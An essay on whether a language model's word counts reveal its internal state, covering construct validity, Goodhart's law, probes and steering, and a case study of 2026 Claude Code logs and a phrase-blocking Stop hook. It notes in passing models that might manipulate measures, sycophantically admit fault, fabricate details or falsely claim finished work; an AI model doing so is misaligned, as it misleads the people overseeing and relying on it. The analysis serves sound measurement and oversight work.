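# Using a language model's own words as a measure of its internal state

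## What a word count can and cannot say about a model

Chat assistants and coding agents run on language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece. People who want to know how a model is working can usually see only its output, so they count words in it. They take "wait" as a sign of deliberation and "I'm not sure" as a sign of uncertainty. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the programmer benvanik (2026) found that a coding agent's use of "simplest" rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per 1,000 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) and took the rise as a sign of low effort.

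All these readings infer an internal state from a word. An internal state here means whatever in the model's computation, beyond the text it has produced, governs what it does next. The term does not imply that the model experiences anything. A marker word is a word or phrase that someone takes as a sign of such a state. Its word rate is the number of times it occurs per unit of activity, such as per 1,000 words or 1,000 tool calls. Marker words are proxies, which means they are easy to measure and stand in for something that is hard to measure. How well they do so depends first on how a word gets into the output.

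### How a model produces a word

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Layer by layer, the network turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(z), where z is its score, by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

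Many things raise or lower a word's score. The model first learns to predict text from a vast collection, so it picks up the habits of textbooks, forums and code comments. In later training, developers reward some answers over others, which makes particular phrasings more likely, including some that nobody set out to encourage. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product's developer places before the conversation, adds vocabulary and requests. If a user asks for the simplest fix, "simplest" becomes likelier in the reply, and once the reply contains the word, a second use becomes likelier still. Operators can also flatten or sharpen all the probabilities at once with a setting called temperature. An internal state such as low effort, if the model has one, acts on the same scores as these other influences.

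Adding an amount d to a token's score multiplies its odds by exp(d), so a small increase of 0.69 roughly doubles the probability of a rare word. A slight change of style can produce such a doubling, which looks dramatic on a chart.

### The arithmetic of a word rate

Suppose that a share p of a model's turns (a turn is one reply) is in the state of interest. Inside the state the marker word appears at rate a, outside it at rate b. If turns are of similar length, the overall word rate is

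r = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In an invented example, p = 0.2, and a and b are 10 and 1 per 1,000 words, so r = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Some months later, the rate has doubled to 5.6. The table lists a few ways this could have happened.

| What changed | p | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| The state became more common | 0.51 | 10 | 1 | 5.6 |
| The word became twice as common everywhere | 0.20 | 20 | 2 | 5.6 |
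| The word became more common outside the state | 0.20 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| The state became rarer while the wording changed | 0.10 | 20 | 4 | 5.6 |

Nobody can tell these cases apart using only the count, because there is one equation with three unknowns. In the last row, the word rate has doubled even though the state has become half as common.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (r − b)/(a − b), so an analyst who knows a and b can recover p. To find a and b, the analyst needs turns from the same model, under the same conditions, whose state is clear from other evidence. Someone who kept using a = 10 and b = 1 after both had doubled would calculate that the state covers 51% of turns, when the true figure is still 20%. If a equals b, the word rate is the same whatever p is, so it carries no information about the state.

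A single occurrence of the word is weaker evidence of the state than it may seem. At the starting point, 2.0 of the 2.8 occurrences per 1,000 words, or about 71%, come from inside the state. If the state covered only 2% of turns, with a and b unchanged, that share would fall to about 17%, even though the word is ten times as frequent inside the state as outside it.

The choice of denominator can also make a comparison misleading. If an agent begins to write twice as much prose around each tool call, nearly every word's rate per 1,000 tool calls will double, even though its rate per 1,000 words stays the same.

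Larger logs do not fix any of these problems. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to explain why. Ruler readings scatter around a person's true height, so the average of many readings converges on it. People overstate their height on dating sites, men more than women, and averaging does not remove that error. Similarly, a million more turns would give a very precise estimate of r but would not show which row of the table produced it.

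### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long ago, since they cannot observe anxiety or rigidity directly either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to defend the claim that a test score reflects a hidden attribute, which they called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what its users claim it measures.

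Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. A test of ambition should show some correlation with social class and vocational aim, so we can fairly safely reject that interpretation.

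Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to computing, where they argue that people tend to treat a number as if it were the thing it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that judge other output, so an analyst who replaces a word count with a model's rating of "effort" still has to validate a proxy. For marker words, the framework amounts to three practical tests.

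One test of a word count is whether it agrees with other measures. If "simplest" marks low effort, sessions where the model uses it often should also have more failed tests or more unfinished work. The other measure has to be sound too. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which counts arrests as if they were crimes. It would probably agree with other scores that do the same, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw. Similarly, two marker words can become more frequent together because of a single change in style.

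A good measure should also stay the same when only irrelevant things change. For a marker word, these include the topic, the user's phrasing and the product's name. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for their need for care. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Cronbach and Meehl cite a reasoning test on which scores depended heavily on test-takers' habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. A count of a model's hedging words may likewise reflect a habit of phrasing.

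The most informative test is to change the model's state on purpose and see whether its use of the word changes too. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching a pupil for a test. If the pupil's schoolwork improves along with the score, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, it is a poor one. They also mention the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning.

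Experiments of this kind are far easier to run on a model than on a patient. An experimenter can give the model harder problems or change its reasoning effort, a product setting that controls how much chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer) it tends to produce. The experimenter can also tell the model to avoid the marker word, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

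### Probes and steering

Researchers with access to the network can compare the model's words with its activations. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the activations. Researchers collect activations from many passages for which they know whether the property holds, such as questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. They fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, then apply it to new text. If the probe's output and the frequency of the marker word rise and fall together, the two measures agree. This test is weak if the marker word was common in one group of training passages, because the probe may have learned to detect the word instead of the property.

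In the corresponding experiment, called steering, researchers pick a direction v in the space of activations, often the average difference between the two groups of passages. They add a multiple of it while the model runs, so that an activation h becomes h + k·v, with k setting the strength. If a direction for uncertainty raises the rate of "I'm not sure" and also makes the model decline more questions or look up more facts, that supports reading the phrase as a sign of uncertainty. If only the phrase becomes more common, the direction may control little more than wording. Probes and steering therefore need their own validation, but unlike word counts, they don't automatically change when the output's vocabulary does.

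### Validity in degrees

Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to use these tests to estimate how much validity a measure has, rather than to declare it valid or invalid, and they showed how to set bounds on the estimate. If a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity as they define it, then at least 16% (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. That leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on that share. An analyst could set similar bounds for a marker word, using reply length as the irrelevant variable.

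Word counts are still worth pursuing when the only standard to check them against is crude. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and thermometers then turned out to be far more consistent than touch. A word count that starts from rough human ratings of transcripts could similarly improve on those ratings if it predicted things they miss.

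Psychologists have long studied people by counting their words. They use dictionary programs, the best known being Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, to sort a person's words into categories and compare the frequencies. One often-repeated finding is that people with depression use "I" and "me" somewhat more than others do. The association is small, so it helps in comparing large groups but is a poor guide to any one person. Researchers also can't assume that it holds for a language model, because the training data contain writing by depressed, hesitant and confident people, and a model can produce any of these styles on request.

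### Goodhart's law

So far nobody has acted on the count. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, restated the point in terms of measures and targets. The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

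*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which involve different mechanisms.

The regressional variant requires only noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for high error. Of the ten transcripts with the most uses of "wait" out of a thousand, some will rank that high because of accidents of phrasing, so the group will contain less deliberation than its counts suggest. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the expected shortfall is half, so a transcript four units above average on the measure is, on average, two units above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest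 variant to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount in advance.

In the extremal variant, selection picks out cases so extreme that the word count no longer has its usual relationship to the model's internal state. A few "wait"s may accompany careful checking, but a model that writes four hundred of them in one transcript has probably got stuck in a loop. Discounting for noise does not fix this, because data from ordinary transcripts do not show that the relationship fails at extreme counts.

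The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that connects it to the goal. A developer who bans "simplest" in the system prompt can bring the count to zero without changing the code. In a related example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may be both longer and better, but training that favours length makes answers longer while their quality stays the same.

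Adversarial cases involve a second party with aims of its own. A company that knows its customers see "I'm not sure" as a sign of honesty can train its model to write the phrase more often. The second party could in principle be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems will be able to.

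*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing a measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large, and that long-tailed gaps favour the strong form. Word counts may be prone to the strong form, since one looping session can contain more uses of a word than a hundred normal ones.

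### Three ways for a marker word to fail

A marker word can also mislead when nobody has optimized anything, and people often blame Goodhart's law for failures that have other causes.

Sometimes the word never tracked the state. The formula's a and b were about equal from the start, and the word seemed a good sign only because of what it would mean coming from a person. Sometimes the word tracked the state until a style shift, a change in the model's wording that can happen without a change in the state. A new model, new training or a new system prompt changed a and b, so the old conversion from count to state stopped working. And sometimes the word tracked the state until someone selected on it, by rewarding it, penalising it or choosing outputs by how often it appeared. Only this last case is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimization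 to cause the collapse.

Each failure needs a different response. If the word never tracked the state, better calibration won't help, and the analyst needs another measure. If the model's style has shifted, new estimates of a and b can restore the measure, but the analyst has to repeat the work with every release. If the word is under selection, new estimates will keep becoming outdated for as long as the selection continues, so it is better to keep the marker word out of training and check it against evidence that nobody is optimizing.

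Training can make a style shift hard to distinguish from selection. If the people who rate answers prefer modest ones, training will reward "I'm not sure", which counts as selection even though no one decided to target the phrase. If training rewarded brevity and the phrase became rarer as replies got shorter, the change is a style shift. The two can look identical in the logs, and people outside the company can't tell them apart unless they know what the training rewarded.

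## "Simplest" in the Claude Code logs of early 2026

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, complained publicly that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got much worse since February. Her complaint is issue 42796 in the product's bug tracker on GitHub. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates it to 2 April and counts more than 2,200 reactions within days. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar stories, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. But the figures seem to come from one person's logs, since the programmer Ben Vanik (benvanik on GitHub), who posted the full analysis, introduced it as Claude's work on "my extensive data".

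The logs contain 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Most of the work is systems programming, such as compilers and graphics drivers. The analysis divides the logs into four periods.

| Measure | Good (30 Jan–12 Feb) | Transition (13 Feb–7 Mar) | Degraded (8–23 Mar) | Late (24 Mar–1 Apr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | not given | 4.7 | 6.3 |
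| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

benvanik treats self-corrections such as "oh wait" and "actually," as contradictions that the model would have settled in its chain of thought if it had thought for longer. benvanik also says that when the model writes "simplest", the word is "a signal that it is optimizing for the least effort" instead of working out which approach is correct.

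The analysis supports this with a two-hour stretch in which the model used "simplest" six times while writing code that it later called "lazy and wrong", "rushed" and "sloppy". This is weak evidence, because someone picked the stretch for its fit with the claim and the model made these admissions after the user had objected. All three quoted admissions begin with "You're right". A model that agrees with an annoyed user will write such sentences whether or not it worked carelessly, so the admissions have the same weakness as "simplest" and can't validate it as a marker.

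### Who wrote the report, and whose words it counts

Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the complaint was about, wrote the report. It inferred its effort from log files, as an outsider would, and wrote in a closing note, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." Its sentence about least effort is therefore an inference from the logs, not a first-hand account of why it writes "simplest". The user it worked for already believed that February had gone downhill and March was a complete loss, and the labels "good" and "degraded" in the tables reflect that judgement.

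The report's most dramatic figure for "simplest", a rise of 642%, describes the user's prompts, not the model's output. The user wrote the word 0.01 times per 1,000 words before 8 March and 0.09 times afterwards. The report's totals are 318,515 words before and 203,906 after, so the 642% rise corresponds to 4 uses in the first set and 19 in the second. Fifteen more uses in almost four thousand prompts could come from a few frustrating sessions.

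benvanik interprets these 19 uses as the user naming the model's new habit, and that may well be right. But then the two counts are not independent, since the model tends to repeat words from the user's prompts.

The model itself also used "simplest" fewer times than one might expect from the size of the logs. The report gives no raw totals for the word, but its figures on edits allow an estimate. In the good period, 72 edits made up 6.2% of all edits, and edits made up 7.1% of tool calls, which implies about 16,000 tool calls and roughly 45 uses of "simplest". The same arithmetic gives about 13,000 tool calls and 80 uses for the late period. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the uses come in clusters (six in two hours), so the rates are less certain than they would be if the uses were independent.

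The baseline has another weakness. A separate cost table lists only 1,498 requests to the model for all of February. One request seldom leads to ten or more tool calls, so that few requests are unlikely to have produced the 16,000 calls of the good period, and at least one of the totals is probably incomplete. Claude also deleted most of the January logs.

### What else changed between January and April

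Much of what surrounded the model changed while these logs accumulated. The dates below come from the report itself, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (late April), dated copies of the system prompt, and Boris Cherny's reply to the complaint. Cherny is on the Claude Code team and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 arrives, with adaptive thinking as its default |
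| Probably between 20 February and 20 March | "Try the simplest approach first" enters the system prompt |
| Early March | The user goes from 1–3 parallel sessions to 5–10 or more |
| 3 or 4 March | The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium |
| 5–12 March | The text of the model's thinking disappears from the logs |
| 26 March | A bug begins to discard earlier reasoning in some sessions |
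| 7 April | The default effort returns to high |
| By 10 April | The "simplest approach" line leaves the prompt |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |

The most obvious rival explanation is the system prompt, which contained the marker word. *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) reproduces the prompt for version 2.1.81, dated 20 March, which includes instructions to "Try the simplest approach first without going in circles", not to overdo it and to be extra concise. Because an agent sends its system prompt with every request, the word was in the model's context whenever it generated text.

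The copies give only a range of dates for when Anthropic added the line. *Claude Code*, a reference page on version 2.1.50 of 20 February, doesn't have it. The page does include similar advice in different words, for example that the right amount of complexity is the minimum the task needs. But the page is an edited copy, and Anthropic assembles the prompt from more than 250 pieces that it includes or omits depending on the circumstances, so a line missing from one copy may have been present in another user's session.

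The line's removal is easier to date. *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* (roman01la, 2026), published on 2 April, is a script that finds the line and replaces it. On 10 April a commenter there found the line missing from version 2.1.100. So it was very probably in the prompt for the whole late period, when "simplest" reached its highest rate. If the February copy is accurate, the line was absent for the whole good period. The instruction therefore fits the published counts at least as well as a fall in effort does.

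The version of the prompt for Anthropic's staff did not include the line. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) compared the two versions after the company accidentally released Claude Code's source code in readable form. Instead of the line, the staff version had numerical limits on message length, along with instructions to point out nearby bugs and to run the tests before reporting that work was finished. This difference may be relevant to the remark in Anthropic's account that internal use did not at first reproduce the complaints. Anthropic doesn't name the prompt as a reason, but it promises that more of its staff will use the public version.

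The change of model might also explain the increased use of "simplest". According to the date Cherny gives, Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking both arrived three days before the good period ended, so that period mixes two setups. With adaptive thinking, the model determines how long it thinks on each turn, whereas earlier versions had a fixed thinking budget. Opus 4.6 might use "simplest" more often than its predecessor as a matter of style, unrelated to effort.

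The user's work also changed. In February he ran a few sessions on two parts of one large project. In March he ran many sessions at once across ten projects, and 26% of the requests came from subagents, which are copies of the agent that the main agent starts for research or review. Programmers also use "simplest" in careful work, such as when looking for the simplest program that still triggers a bug. More debugging would lead to more of these uses, and the report doesn't separate them from uses that describe a shortcut.

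The report also doesn't give the number of words per tool call. If that number doubled between early February and late March, the rise in "simplest" from 2.7 to 6.3 would be only about 17% when measured per 1,000 words. The number could also have fallen, because the prompt included instructions to be brief, and then the rise per word would be larger than the reported one.

The amount of work done per tool call can vary with the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran the same models on the same coding tasks in two harnesses. The models took two to seven times as many turns in Claude Code as in a leaner harness, with similar success. About half of their tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22% in the leaner harness.

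The report doesn't state whether it searched the model's thinking text for "simplest" while that text was still in the logs. If it searched only the visible messages, the rate could rise because the model had moved some of its deliberation out of the chain of thought and into its messages. The report proposes the same explanation for "oh wait", which could appear more often in messages even if the model had no more second thoughts than before. Counting a few neutral words in the same output, such as "because" or "file", would show how much of the rise is specific to "simplest", but the report doesn't make this comparison.

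### The evidence that effort did fall

The decline the user noticed may still have been real. Three weeks after Laurenzo filed the issue, Anthropic confirmed that it had lowered the default effort on 4 March (Cherny says 3 March) because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". It also says that output generally improves the longer the model thinks, which is the report's main thesis.

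The bug of 26 March caused a different problem. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its reasons for an edit are available on later turns. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The model had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug was active on seven of the nine days in the late period, and someone who keeps many sessions open will often leave one idle long enough to trigger it.

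Cherny gave the most direct evidence about effort in a later reply about five sessions that another user had sent him. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, but the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning. This links the amount of reasoning to the quality of the work within single sessions, although the sessions came from a user who was already complaining, and Cherny mentions only a handful of turns. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions soon reported more bad results with it off.

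The report's best evidence is the fall in files read per edit, from 6.6 to 2.0, because a change in vocabulary alone can't make a model open fewer files. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, even though the 20 March prompt included an instruction to read a file before changing it.

Fewer file reads can have harmless causes. An agent doesn't need to reopen a file it already has in view, and according to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1.75, released between the February and March copies of the prompt, gave some subscribers a much larger context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Subagents may also have done some of the reading. These causes are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the user was interrupting the model about twelve times as often by the end.

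The weekly figures, however, make the cause harder to identify. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 and 5.2 in the first two full weeks of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. This drop came before Anthropic lowered the default effort and, if the copy of 20 February is reliable, before it added the "simplest approach" line. Of the dated changes, only Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking came early enough to explain most of the drop.

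The report gives a figure for the transition period for every rate in the table above except "simplest". It is therefore unclear whether use of the word also jumped in mid-February or only in March, when the instruction was probably in place. Anyone with the logs could find out in minutes by counting its uses each week.

### Estimating thinking that nobody can read

The report also describes an attempt to measure the model's thinking directly. Each block of thinking in a log carries a signature, a string of characters that stays in the file even when the text is missing. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length correlated at r = 0.971, so one accounts for about 94% of the variation in the other. benvanik used signature lengths to estimate the median length of a block's text at about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March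 and 600 from 12 March on.

Cherny replied that the setting that removes thinking from the logs is "UI-only", meaning that it hides the text from the user without changing the thinking or its budget. He suggested that Claude may have concluded there was no thinking because it found none in the transcripts. This answers the report's opening claim well, which ties the loss of quality to the weeks when the text disappeared. But it doesn't answer the estimate from signatures, which doesn't depend on visible text and puts most of the decline before the hiding began.

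Cherny did not dispute that decline. He offered two causes, adaptive thinking and the lower default effort. He dated the lower default to 3 March, which is too late to affect a median from late February, so adaptive thinking is the more likely cause.

The correlation of 0.971 shows only that signatures tracked text length while both were visible. If Anthropic changed the signature format when it began to hide the text, the old conversion would give wrong lengths from then on, and the correlation would not reveal the error.

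The median length of a block is also an incomplete measure of how much the model thinks. Under adaptive thinking, the model may skip thinking on some turns. Those turns leave no block, so the median excludes them and overstates the thinking. The median could also fall while the total stayed the same, if the model switched from one long block per task to many short ones. The baseline of 2,200 characters comes from ten days that ended the day before Opus 4.6 arrived, according to Cherny's date, so the comparison may be between two different models.

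Even a perfect measure of reasoning length would not measure how much work a model did. When Weinberger and Hozez told models to think deeply, the models wrote about 2.2 times as much reasoning, but the median number of hypotheses, checks and pieces of evidence in it did not rise.

The median estimated length of a thinking block did not fall after Anthropic lowered the default effort, which doesn't fit well with the report's explanation. It was 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 later on. Perhaps this user had chosen his own effort setting, which the report doesn't mention. Shorter thinking blocks don't explain why, over the same weeks, self-corrections rose from 15.9 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls and reads per edit fell from 2.8 to 2.0.

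### How one instruction can change both word and conduct

The "simplest approach" line in the prompt could by itself explain why "simplest" rose as reading fell. The model may repeat the word from the prompt when it explains a choice ("the simplest approach here is to..."). A model that follows the line will also look for a small fix and may stop reading once it has found one. The word and the shortcut would then appear in the same sessions, and the agreement between the two measures would be weaker support for the marker word's construct validity.

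An invented example shows how strong the resulting agreement can be. Suppose a model averages 3 uses of "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls and 6 files read per edit without the line, and 6 uses and 2 files with it. Sessions vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the word and 2 for the reads, and the two measures are unrelated under either prompt. An analyst who pools equal numbers of both kinds of session will find a correlation of −0.5, which looks like solid validation even though the word doesn't help predict how much the model reads among sessions with the same prompt.

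In that situation, an analyst could still infer from "simplest" that the model had received the instruction and was following it. But the remedy would be to edit the prompt, whereas the request to Anthropic in the report is for more thinking.

There is some experimental evidence that wording like this changes how models behave. Weinberger and Hozez, who work for the vendor PointFive, fixed their hypotheses and measures in advance and tested seven models on 24 programming tasks with hidden tests. In their main set of 4,644 runs, they varied the wording of the user's request but kept the task the same. In one version, they limited the scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and specified when to stop. On clearly specified tasks, this version did no harm; the models diagnosed problems and checked their work as before.

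On a task with an ambiguous specification, the same wording led models to look for less evidence. Three of the five runs with that wording failed the hidden tests because the model had not opened a requirements file in the repository, and none of the five runs with the ordinary request failed. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about one time in twelve. The result is still the closest experimental parallel to the Claude Code case, since a request for a small change made agents read less. Large systems projects have many requirements that are not in the prompt, so the effect would probably be more common there than on short benchmark tasks.

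### The patched prompt

roman01la tried changing Claude Code's prompt directly. The script replaces eleven passages that, in its creator's view, push the model to cut corners. In place of the "simplest approach" line, the model reads that it should choose the approach that "correctly and completely solves the problem". Other replacements tell it to fix related problems that it comes across and to explore the code thoroughly.

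The test was to translate Box2D, a physics library of about 30,000 lines of C in 56 files, into JavaScript. With the original prompt, Claude Code wrote 1,419 lines and found collisions by comparing every object with every other, which is easy to program but slow. With the patched prompt, it wrote 1,885 lines and used Box2D's tree structure instead. It also copied Box2D's method of splitting each time step into four and used ten of the library's constants, up from two.

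The difference goes in the expected direction, but each prompt was run only once, and the same prompt can produce quite different programs each time. All eleven passages changed together, so the comparison does not support roman01la's claim that three of them, including the "simplest approach" line, mattered most. The person who wrote the patches also judged the results, mainly by how closely they resembled the original library, and published no tests of whether either version worked correctly. Nobody counted how often "simplest" appeared in the two transcripts.

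Later logs will not resolve the question either. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, had removed the "simplest approach" line by 10 April, and fixed the reasoning bug that same day. If the rate of "simplest" fell in mid-April, any of the three changes could have caused it. Anthropic has since removed most of the system prompt for newer models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, so the rates from early 2026 are not a baseline for what Claude Code writes now.

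### Varying the prompt and the effort separately

An experiment could separate these causes. It would use one version of the model and a fixed set of tasks, each starting from the same copy of a repository. Half of the runs would have the "simplest approach" line in the system prompt. Half of each group would run at high effort and the rest at medium. Adaptive thinking would be turned off or varied as a third factor. For every run, the experimenter would record uses of "simplest" per 1,000 words of visible text, the number of files the model read before its first edit, and whether the code passed hidden tests.

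| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Simplest" rises with the line and doesn't respond to effort | The word tracks the instruction |
| "Simplest" rises at medium effort, with or without the line | The word carries information about effort |
| "Simplest" rises at medium effort only when the line is present | The word is usable under that one prompt and needs new calibration after any edit |
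| Reading falls at medium effort while "simplest" stays put | Effort changes conduct, and the word misses it |

Another set of runs could reword the instruction, for example as "begin with the approach that needs the fewest changes". If the model then read as little as before but seldom wrote "simplest", that would mean it had largely been repeating the word from the prompt.

The experiment needs more data than the patching comparison had, but a reasonable amount. At the rates in the logs, a session of 100 tool calls contains "simplest" less than once on average. Each combination needs about 5,500 tool calls, or 55 such sessions, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.7 and 6.3 uses per 1,000 calls, and more if the uses cluster. Some tasks should have ambiguous specifications, because that is where the request for a small change did harm in Weinberger and Hozez's tests.

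The experiment also has to run in Claude Code itself, because the effect of effort can differ greatly between harnesses. When Weinberger and Hozez gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same five tasks in two harnesses, the same automatic control of effort cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and 75% in the other. Users can already set the effort with a command, and for its April account Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One of those tests led Anthropic to withdraw a limit on message length, but the account includes no result for the line about the simplest approach.

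## A script that blocks listed phrases

benvanik also acted on the model's words while it worked. He wrote a script, stop-phrase-guard.sh, that keeps Claude Code from ending its turn if its last message contains one of 49 phrases, such as "pre-existing", "should I continue" or "good stopping point". benvanik published the script with the log analysis and cites the number of times it fired as evidence that the model had begun to think less. In Hacker News' *Issue*, the forum's discussion of the complaint, he posts as noxa and calls the phrases "strong indicators of shallow thinking". So he uses the script both as a tool that keeps the agent working and as a gauge of its internal state. It could succeed as a tool and still fail as a gauge.

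### From phrase to correction

Claude Code lets users set up scripts, called hooks, that run at certain points in its work. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a Stop hook runs when the main agent has finished responding, and it receives the text of the final message. If the hook returns "block" with a reason, the agent has to continue, and the model receives the reason.

benvanik's script goes through these steps:

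1. It checks a flag that shows whether the agent is already continuing because of a Stop hook. If so, the script lets it stop.
2. It reads the final message and, if there is no text, lets the agent stop.
3. It goes down the list, ignoring capital letters, until a phrase matches any part of the message.
4. It blocks the stop, sends back the fixed correction that belongs to that phrase, and ignores the rest of the list.
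5. If nothing matches, the agent stops as usual.

| Group in the script | Phrases | Example | Correction (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | 11 | "not caused by my" | You own every change |
| Known limitations | 4 | "future work" | Fix it now or describe the fix |
| Session length | 13 | "good stopping point" | If the task isn't done, continue |
| Asking permission | 21 | "should I continue" | Do not ask |

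Because of the first step, the script can't block the agent twice in a row. The next time the agent tries to stop after a block, it can use any message, even one that repeats the phrase. benvanik added this rule to avoid an endless loop.

The script searches only the final message, not the code, the tests or the user's request. It also misses any message the user interrupts, because Stop hooks don't run then.

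### Three messages

Suppose the agent finds a bug, repairs it, runs the tests and writes "Fixed the existing bug in the parser." Because "existing bug" is on the list, the script prevents the agent from stopping and sends "NOTHING IS PRE-EXISTING. Investigate and fix", even though the agent has just done that. The agent may repeat that the work is finished, or it may look for something else to change.

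This is a false positive, because the script reacts to a phrase when the model has not done what the phrase is supposed to reveal. The sentence "This failure is not pre-existing; my edit caused it and I have fixed it" shows the attitude benvanik wants, but it would also trigger the script because it contains "pre-existing". "The function was getting long, so I split it" would trigger the reply that sessions are unlimited. In a graphics driver, a remark that a thread must "pause here" until the device is ready would trigger an order not to pause.

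Suppose a test fails, and the agent runs it on the original code and sees it fail there too. The agent reports, "This test was already failing before my changes." The report matches the seventh phrase, "before my changes". The script's correction, which begins with a denial that anything is pre-existing, therefore contradicts a true statement that the agent had checked.

benvanik's correction for "pre-existing" gives his reasoning: all builds and tests pass in the shared version of the code, so the agent must have caused any failure. Where that holds, the agent's report can't be true. But a test can also fail because of the machine it runs on or because of a change that somebody else has just merged. In the replies to bcherny in the same forum thread, one user wrote that a "pre-existing issue" never is one, and another answered that Claude had found some in his projects and labelled them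 correctly.

The corrections about session length have a similar problem. They tell the model that sessions are unlimited and that it has no reason to defer work to a new one, but a model that proposes a new session may be giving good advice. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that the model performs worse as its context window fills up, and it recommends a fresh session once a user has corrected the same mistake more than twice.

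In the last example, the agent has finished three of five modules and writes, "Three modules now compile. The other two are ready for you to look at." The agent has stopped early, but its message contains none of the 49 phrases, so the script lets it pass. A single word can also cause a miss, since the list contains "shall I proceed" but not "should I proceed". An agent can also wrongly claim to have finished everything without using any of the phrases.

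Because of both kinds of error, the number of firings is not the number of early stops. If F is the number of firings, q the share of them that hit a real early stop, and c the share of all early stops that the script catches, then the true number is

N = F·q/c

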